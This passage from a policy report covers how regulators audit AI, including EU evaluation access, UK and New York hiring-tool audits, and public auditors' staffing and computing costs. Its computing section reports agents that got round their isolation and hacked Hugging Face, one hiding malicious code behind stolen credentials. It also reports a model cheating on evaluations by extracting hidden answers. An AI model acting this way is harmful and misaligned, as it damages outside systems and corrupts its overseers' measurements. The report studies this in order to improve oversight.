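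Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that with access alone the office would miss important decisions developers make about what "safe" means, which result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The Act does not require developers to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to decide. It would be cheap and would help the office compare companies that use different definitions. But a developer could disclose a poor decision without changing it, so the office would still need minimum criteria of its own.

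### Cost and trade secrets

Companies object that this costs too much. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a survey for a trade association, the App Association, which estimated that technology start-ups in the EU and Britain each lose between €94,000 and €322,000 a year because rules delay their AI products. For small firms directly covered by the rules, the estimate was €160,000 to €453,000. The association has an interest in a high number, and these figures describe start-ups affected by regulation in general, while the duties on systemic risk apply to a few developers that can afford enormous training runs. For them, the larger cost of an evaluation is probably engineers' time and computing, since the Commission may require the model to run at a minimum speed for its testers. The procedural rules do not provide for reimbursement.

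The objection about trade secrets is stronger. Someone who copied a model's weights would have the product of years of research, and developers argue that no contract can fully protect against this. CMS, a law firm that examined the draft rules, noted that the access powers are broad and that the rules tightly structure a developer's defence. In response to concerns about secrecy, the Commission makes confidentiality a condition of the work. It must assess an expert's information security before appointing them, and it can dismiss anyone who fails to maintain it. On the other side of the debate, Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft, saying that it gave developers and the Commission "much-needed legal certainty".

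There may also be a technical way to protect both the model and the test questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested a "double-blind" evaluation. The evaluator's questions and the developer's weights both entered a sealed computing environment in encrypted form. Neither side could see the other's input, so the evaluator could not steal the model and the developer could not train on the questions. Only results that both had agreed to release came out.

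The partners used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, and ran the test on Google's cloud. A regulator might reasonably want hardware that does not come from the company it is examining. The method suits questions with outputs that can be scored, but an examiner who needs to inspect the model's internals, read incident records or find out why a manager stopped a test would still have to see the developer's secrets.

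## Hiring software audited in two ways: a British regulator and a New York City law

Employers use AI tools to search for candidates, score applications and decide who gets an interview. A biased tool can turn away thousands of people before anyone notices, because rejected applicants rarely learn why. In Britain, a regulator's own staff audited companies that make these tools. A New York City law instead requires employers that use such a tool to have an independent auditor check it every year and to publish a summary of the results.

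### The British audits

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people. It can demand documents, carry out compulsory audits, order a company to change its practices, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ICO audited recruitment tools with the companies' consent. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports the results of these audits, which took place between August 2023 and May 2024.

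Some of the tools searched databases for people who might suit a vacancy. Others scored CVs, or assessed candidates through games or video interviews. The ICO left out emotion detection, on which it was preparing separate guidance, and generative AI, although it knew recruiters were increasingly using it.

The auditors examined every company on the same ten subjects, from data security and contracts to accuracy and bias. They read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed the staff responsible for privacy and for the technology. Their method did not include running their own tests on the tools. Like the Dutch auditors, they mainly checked whether organisations had managed the risks and could prove it.

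The audits by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found serious faults. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Several companies guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check their tools for bias. The ICO concluded that the guesses were too inaccurate for that purpose, so the checks could easily miss real bias. Companies often made these guesses without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. One company had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random".

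Another company built a large database of possible candidates from job networking sites and data vendors. The company promised in its privacy notice to keep each profile for one year, but it restarted the year whenever it added new information, so most profiles stayed in the database indefinitely. An auditor who only sent test applications to the tool would not have discovered this.

The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%. The ICO later went back to the companies with significant outstanding problems, reviewed their evidence and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations, which does not necessarily mean that they had fixed the faults.

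This response is encouraging, but companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more willing to change than those that refuse. They also knew that the ICO could return without their permission. When the ICO asked how much the audits had helped, the companies gave scores between 9.0 and 9.7 out of 10. These scores show that the companies found the advice useful, but they are little evidence of whether job applicants are better off.

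The case studies do not name the companies, so an employer cannot use them to avoid a faulty tool. The ICO (2024) did publish a list of questions for employers to ask suppliers before buying.

### New York's annual bias audit

New York City passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) contains the law's text and the department's rules. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

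The audit centres on the impact ratio. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool picks 60 of the men and 39 of the women for interview. The selection rate is 60/200, or 30%, for men and 39/150, or 26%, for women. The women's impact ratio is therefore 26/30, or about 0.87.

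American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Many of the companies the ICO audited also used this "four-fifths rule", which is a rule of thumb and not the legal definition of discrimination. In the example, the women's ratio is above 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although rejected applicants could still sue for discrimination.

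Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's worked example shows why the combinations matter. In it, no racial group has a ratio below 0.84 and women as a whole are at 0.979, but Native American women are at 0.789. There are only 17 of them, however, and their ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but it can also hide how a tool treats the smallest minorities.

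Applicants who do not state their sex or race cause a bigger problem. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by calculating the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have had. The table applies their method to the example above, adding 50 applicants who did not state their sex and keeping the men's selection rate at 30%.

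| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a New York audit | 39/150 = 26% | 0.87 |
| 21 are women, and the tool rejected all 21 | 39/171 = 22.8% | 0.76 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them all | 39/200 = 19.5% | 0.65 |
| All are women, and the tool picked them all | 89/200 = 44.5% | 1.48 |

The last two rows are extreme. The second row is less so, because 21 out of 50 matches the share of women among the other applicants, but it still takes the ratio below 0.8. Of the audits that employers published, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where Gerchick and colleagues could do the calculation, 70% of the impact ratios might have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants.

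For a tool that gives candidates scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias in who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men get an interview but only 5% of the women. The ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.33, and the published audit would not show it.

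### Few audits, and a way to stay out

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, both under 5%. After searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, which often includes some automated processing.

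The city kept no central register, so the researchers had to search websites one by one. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, erasing the older one. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. *New Research*, Consumer Reports' account of its study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the audits.

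These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human recruiter.

An employer might give a tool's score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, a recruiter's reading of the CV 40%, and years of experience 20%. The law would not cover the tool, because its score counts for no more than the recruiter's reading. If the employer moved one percentage point from the recruiter's reading to the tool's score, the law would apply. Applicants would hardly notice the difference, and no outsider could tell which weights the employer used.

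Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* tells employers that they can properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role. The human resources association SHRM reports that a late drafting change narrowed the law's scope, and quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless". Employers also have a good reason to avoid being covered, since a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant's lawyer.

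The published audits therefore come from employers that chose to take part, much like the British ones. Even so, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In an earlier set of 13 reports, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 53%, which counts audits. One audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so a single low one barely changes the percentage of ratios above 0.8.

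Some published audits reveal very little about the tool. An auditor may use invented "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically sound result, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool. Applicants usually cannot tell how much of that data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

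### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Hoodline (2026) reported that the department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools in those two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints of their own. Three-quarters of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless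 they know an employer used it, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers obeyed the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and whether the employers had published the results properly. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so this check could not identify employers that had ignored the law completely.

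Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, had already told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). But a lack of money does not fully explain the problem. The department had a workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for expert help, but the Comptroller found that it had used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

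Without effective checks, the penalties hardly matter. A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000. But if it had a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $3,740. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper.

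The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account largely agrees with DLA Piper's.

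The department has since gained more money and staff and a new research and analytics division under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. In May 2026 a council member proposed a city office that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement action.

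### Separating the causes of failure

New York's system may have failed because the legal duties were weak, because the audited companies paid the auditors, or because the regulator did not check. The British audits and the Comptroller's review help separate these explanations. The British comparison is imperfect, though, because the auditors there audited companies that had volunteered, and did so under a different law.

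The law's weak duties best explain why so many employers could lawfully publish nothing. More inspectors might have caught employers that misdescribed how they used a tool, but inspectors could not have acted against an employer that actually gave the tool only 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions.

British data protection law is harder to avoid this way, because it applies however much weight a recruiter gives the tool. Some British suppliers tried to reduce their duties by calling themselves "processors", companies that handle data only on a client's instructions. The ICO's auditors looked at how the suppliers used the data and found that several had mislabelled themselves. In New York, nobody routinely checked an employer's decision that the law did not cover it.

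The evidence that payment corrupted the New York audits is weaker. The city's rules bar auditors who helped build or use the tool, who work for the employer or the supplier, or who have a financial interest in either. But the company being audited can still choose and pay the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anyone.

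That could be leniency, but there are other explanations. Employers may not publish audits that go badly, and the law requires little more than arithmetic, so auditors have less room to be generous. More than half of the published audits included a ratio below 0.8, so auditors were not hiding every bad result. A better test would compare auditors who do the same work but are paid in different ways, as a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

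The Comptroller's review gives the clearest evidence about checking because it covered the same 32 companies as the department's review, under the same law and with the same auditors. The Comptroller's review was more careful and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. A formal investigation might not confirm some of the 17, but the department's review would look inadequate unless most of them were wrong.

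Fixing one cause could make another more important. If New York introduced a pass mark of 0.8, an employer with a ratio of 0.78 would have a strong incentive to find an auditor willing to choose more favourable data. The city would then need to change how auditors are paid or check their work much more closely. Changing who pays would not affect employers that never commission an audit.

A register would be an inexpensive first step. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. The city could also require employers that use hiring software to file a short signed statement if they decide the law does not apply to them, giving the weight of each factor in their hiring decisions. Inspectors could then check these statements, and it would be easier to punish an employer for a false statement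 than for saying nothing.

Lawmakers in New York State have proposed bills that rely less on the regulator. The bills would close the gap in the definition and let applicants sue employers and the tools' developers and sellers. Lawsuits could make up for a shortage of inspectors, but applicants would first have to learn that a tool had been used on them and get enough data to show it was biased.

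New York's system has one advantage over the British audits. It names employers and publishes figures that outsiders can recalculate, which is how researchers found many of its faults. Outsiders cannot check the ICO's anonymous case studies this way. A stronger system would use public auditors with access to company records, as in Britain, and publish results for each named tool every year.

### Money and skills at British regulators

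Britain has no general AI regulator, so existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. The ICO can examine whether a recruitment tool uses personal information fairly, but the main law against discrimination in hiring is the Equality Act, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces. The government has held the commission's budget at £17.1 million since 2016, while prices have risen by roughly 40%, so the money buys nearly 30% less. That budget has to cover all of the commission's work on equality and human rights, and it is about a quarter of what the AI Security Institute receives.

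In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. Critics, including the Commons science committee, considered this far too little. Split equally between ten regulators, it would come to £1 million each, enough to employ about ten specialists for a year at £100,000 apiece. A one-off grant can pay for training and software, but a regulator cannot safely hire permanent staff with money that will run out.

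Regulators can save some money by learning from each other. The ICO and the regulators for competition, financial services and communications form a voluntary group, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In April 2026 the DRCF (2026) announced that it had refreshed a group in which their staff share methods for auditing AI systems. In November 2025 the staff group had compared each regulator's legal powers to investigate companies' use of AI, and in March 2026 it discussed how to use powers to demand information, including how to word requests so that companies give more useful answers.

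Later sessions are due to cover live tests and tests with synthetic data, which would fill the main gap in the ICO's recruitment audits. For instance, an auditor could give a hiring tool pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. The group also plans to look at accreditation for auditors and to invite outside experts.

The equality commission is not one of the forum's four members, although the forum invites other regulators to get in touch. If it joined, it could learn from the ICO's experience with recruitment software and avoid the expense of repeating some of the same mistakes. It would still need people to carry out the work, and a small regulator may struggle to spare technical staff for the ten months or so that the ICO's recruitment audits took.

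## How many staff and how much computing a public auditor needs

No government has audited frontier models thoroughly for long enough to show how many people the work takes. In 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated the number by comparing AI with industries that governments already audit and by asking experts how long each part of an AI audit would take. They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remained as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as it appeared to be. They call their figures rough first estimates, and some of them are flawed.

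### Nine industries as a yardstick

The study covers audits of civil aircraft, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and large online platforms, and of cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. Stein and colleagues rated each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven factors and averaged the ratings. Most of the factors have no official measure, so the researchers used proxies.

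| Factor | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact in Britain's National Risk Register |
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of international standards, and the share still in draft |
| Cost of checking | How invasive the tests are |
| Secrecy | How strictly the rules restrict product information |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index |
| Specialised skills | Typical private-sector salary |
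| Public attention | Number of Google News results |

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, so it is higher when a few companies dominate. For AI, Stein and colleagues assumed two companies with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives an index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. They counted anything above 1,000 as high.

Cyber security at nuclear plants had an average rating of about 2.7, aviation 2.4 and medical devices 2.3. In all three, a public body takes part in every step of the audit. Accounting and radio devices averaged 1.4, and private firms do most of the audit work in both. Stein and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by the first four factors, because high ratings on them make an auditor's independence more important than its efficiency. With only nine cases, though, some of the pattern may come from each industry's political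 history.

AI scored from 1.7 to 2.9. The low end is close to the score for credit ratings (1.5), which about 30 public staff oversee, and the high end is above the score for nuclear plants. So the comparison supports hiring hundreds of auditors only if one already believes that advanced AI could do serious harm. That belief was easier to dispute in 2024 than it is now, after AI agents have hacked outside companies and a government system.

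### Scaling the staff by revenue

To estimate how many staff a public AI auditor needs, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public staff auditing each comparison industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has 1,822 such staff and $63 billion in revenue, or 28.92 staff per billion dollars. At that ratio, AI would need 723 people, which they published as a range of 600 to 900.

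The industry is much larger now. Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The total of about $131 billion is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure, because it covers worldwide sales and leaves out every other developer, but it is good enough to illustrate the method.

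| Audited industry | Public staff | Staff per $1bn of revenue | Published range for AI at $25bn | Same ratio at $131bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 | about 860 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 | about 3,800 |
| Nuclear cyber security | 36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | about 8,700 |

This comparison is not a sound basis for hiring 8,700 people. The nuclear row is the weakest because it divides staff by the $0.36 billion that nuclear plants spend on cyber security, while the aviation row uses the aircraft industry's revenue. Nuclear plants earn far more than they spend on security, so dividing by their revenue would give a much smaller number. The row also contains an arithmetic error, since 36 divided by 0.36 is 100, not 66.67. Only 12 of the 36 people work on the cyber security programme, while the others check whether staff are fit for duty and run mock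 attacks on the plants.

The aviation figure also relies on guesswork, because the Federal Aviation Administration does not say how many of its staff audit aircraft. Stein and colleagues assumed that each division splits its staff evenly across its listed tasks.

Even with perfect data, staff need not grow in line with revenue. A developer that sells the same model to twice as many customers may double its revenue, but the auditor still has one model to test. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry may not track the demand for audits. In their data, the medical device industry earns nearly three times as much as the aircraft industry but has a third fewer public auditors.

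Revenue also changes too quickly to plan staffing by. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the two companies' combined annual rate at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. Under the aviation ratio, a regulator would have had to grow from about 870 people to 3,000 in eight months. In October, Mills (2026) corrected OpenAI's figure in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Under the same ratio, that would have removed nearly 600 auditors, although the correction didn't change how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

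### Counting the work instead

The study's other method starts from the work of auditing one advanced model, using a questionnaire about the staff and time needed. Eleven people answered it: three from AI developers, three from government testing teams, three from non-profit auditors and two from universities. The table gives their estimates for a future in which the risks are high.

| Part of the audit | Staff | Time |
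|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 | 1 week |
| Adversarial tests by experts, such as biologists | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Tests of what the model can do with extra tools, or might do unprompted | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of wider effects on society | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Judging the evidence from the model tests | 3–20 | 1 month |
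| Tests of the developer's cyber security | 2–5 | 1 month |

The four largest parts add up to between 40 and 400 months of work for each model. If five developers each submit five models a year, as in the American example above, the auditor would need between 83 (25 × 40 ÷ 12) and 833 (25 × 400 ÷ 12) people for these tests alone. If only one model in five were new enough to need all four, it would need between 17 and 167 people.

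This is a better basis for a budget than revenue, because a government can see which assumptions the cost depends on. It also shows that a law requiring a full test of every minor version would take five times as many testers as one requiring it only for major releases. However, the estimates are the opinions of eleven people, gathered before AI agents could work unaided for days, and the upper figure is ten times the lower one.

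A permanent staff large enough for the busiest month would have too little to do in other months. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance. Such a pool would help with a rush of new models, as long as the experts already had security clearance and were not all working for the developers.

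### Roles and pay

Where public bodies test complex products themselves, most of their auditors are technical specialists. Stein and colleagues put the share at 70–90% in aviation and medical devices and 40–60% in nuclear cyber security. Some of these shares come from the kinds of job on an agency's careers page, so they are only approximate. An AI auditor that tested models directly would probably need about three-quarters. The study does not divide its totals by role, but an auditor with 200 staff might look like this:

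| Role | Main work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Test designers | Decide what would count as evidence of a danger, and write the tests | 25 |
| Machine-learning engineers | Run and fine-tune models, and build the tools that agents use | 50 |
| Biology, chemistry and cyber specialists | Judge whether a model's help would work in practice | 40 |
| Social scientists | Study how people use and respond to models | 15 |
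| Security staff | Protect models and test questions, and contain agents during tests | 20 |
| Governance auditors | Check records, interview staff and follow up on promises | 20 |
| Lawyers | Draft demands for access and defend decisions in court | 10 |
| Managers and administrators | Schedule tests, recruit staff and buy computing | 20 |

The first five roles make up 150 of the 200 posts, but the balance would change with the auditor's duties. A public evaluator without legal powers needs fewer lawyers, while a regulator that leaves most testing to private firms needs more governance auditors and fewer engineers. It is easy to underestimate how many security staff an auditor needs. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key that gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, access to public AI models. Two months later, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully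 to reach internal data. METR (2026) found no sign that the attackers had obtained anything sensitive, but described both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A government body holding unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

Engineers are the most expensive audit staff to hire. Stein and colleagues collected market salaries in 2024 and found that a deep-learning engineer typically earned $150,000 to $182,000, a cyber security analyst about $120,000, and a financial accountant $85,000 to $95,000. A government that puts all its auditors on one pay scale will therefore attract accountants more easily than engineers.

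These salaries are averages across all employers, and the leading laboratories pay far more, often partly in shares. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's best-funded public evaluators, offers its director at most £162,500 (about $211,000 at $1.30 to the pound). That is only about 16% more than an ordinary deep-learning engineer could earn in 2024.

Paying all 150 technical staff an extra $100,000 a year would narrow the pay gap with private companies and cost $15 million. That would add about a sixth to the $91 million that 200 employees already cost by the Institute for Progress's figures, which allow about $455,000 a year for each employee, including overheads. The higher salaries probably still would not match the best private offers. But Stein and colleagues point to earlier research showing that public bodies have built up the expertise they needed even while competing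 with companies for staff, and Britain's institute has recruited well on lower pay.

### What the computing costs

In August 2026, METR published the clearest figure so far for the computing an investigation can use. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to hack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

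The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If the average was three million, and a person can read 20,000 tokens an hour, reading them all once would take 195,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of model access, or roughly $300 per transcript.

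Even if each of the three investigators spent a full month on the work, including the writing, their time would have cost about $114,000 at the Institute for Progress's rates. The computing therefore cost at least three times as much as their time. Twenty-five investigations on this scale would use up the $10 million that Congress gave America's testing centre for 2026.

OpenAI supplied the $400,000 of access free, and METR accepted no fee for its work. At the investigators' request, OpenAI also raised their limit on using the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An outside customer could not count on buying that speed. A public auditor would therefore need either a legal right to computing at the developer's expense or a large budget and hardware of its own. Britain's institute has priority on national research machines, which could run open-weight models, but a closed model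 normally stays on computers that its developer controls or rents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attackers used $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. The model's developer had supplied the credits for free. Although this was theft and not evaluation, it shows how quickly use of a single key can lead to a bill that most public bodies would notice.

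Ordinary tests before release can cost much less. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days, again unpaid, and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It called the evaluation preliminary. The cost of a larger one depends on four numbers that multiply together. Suppose an auditor sets an agent 100 tasks, lets it try each one ten times, and each attempt uses ten million tokens at $5 per million:

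100 × 10 × 10 × $5 = $50,000

If the auditor allows 100 attempts at each task, to imitate a determined attacker, the cost rises to $500,000. Repeating the tests on a version without safeguards doubles it to $1 million, and testing 25 models a year this way costs $25 million. The prices are illustrative and will probably fall, but agents are also taking on longer tasks, which use more tokens, so audits may not get cheaper.

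### Whether automation lowers the bill

Some evaluations already take little staff time because they are automated. The experts in the 2024 study thought that one to three people could run a set of standard benchmarks in a week. It is much less clear that automation saves money on tests of agents, because somebody has to check whether the results mean what they appear to mean.

Tests that a program scores automatically can still take human effort to interpret, as METR found in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the final measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting a cheat as a success makes the model look more capable than it is, while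 counting it as a failure may hide an ability that the model had but did not need to use.

The problem is likely to grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study with eleven contributors, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI also did the analysis, and it made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested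 that the first might have been too harsh.

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on that model to report on its own behaviour. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this dependence could weaken their findings.

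The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, so the investigators couldn't check all of that either and checked samples instead. For example, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but that the transcripts had gaps and covered only a little over 90% of it.

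Sampling like this takes little work and is good for answering questions about the typical case, but it is likely to miss rare events, which are often what an auditor most wants to find. If only one of 1,300 transcripts showed an agent successfully erasing its records, a random sample of 100 would include it less than 8% of the time. The auditor would need to search for such cases, again using AI for most of the work.

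An auditor can make the automation more trustworthy by planting known examples of misconduct in the data and counting how many the AI finds. It can also have a model from a different developer repeat the analysis, since two unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistakes or protect the same agents. Both methods require more computing, and the second means showing one company's confidential records to a competitor's model, unless the auditor can run that model on its own machines.

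Automation lowers the cost of each transcript or test, but probably not the total cost of an audit. METR's investigators wrote that their work would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI, so without it they would realistically have had to run a much narrower investigation. A public auditor that plans to automate should expect to spend less on people who run tests and more on computing and on experienced staff who can tell when a plausible report is wrong. The laboratories also want to hire these engineers and specialists.

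## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

Auditors with enough skill and computing power may still write misleading reports if their income depends on the companies they audit. Some of the strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers changed how pollution auditors worked at about half of 473 industrial plants for two years, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported far more honestly and the plants polluted less.

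### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced a system that requires plants likely to pollute heavily to commission an audit every year. For plants of the kind studied, the auditor is usually a private firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards on paper. The four members of each audit team needed suitable degrees, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor that filed a false report.

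But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors and plant owners told the researchers that plants could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken every reading they reported.

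Both the Board and the plants had a low opinion of the results. One official had a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back, "but we had no proof", according to HKS Case Program (2016), a Harvard teaching case. Plant owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme, complaining that the Board never acted on the reports, and lost in 2010.

The same conflict of interest arises wherever the audited party hires the auditor, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market that worked differently. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client, while one known for leniency attracts more clients. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed most where the agency paid by companies plausibly had the most business at stake.

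### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all eligible small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and 240 stayed under the usual system.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits then repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not when one would happen.

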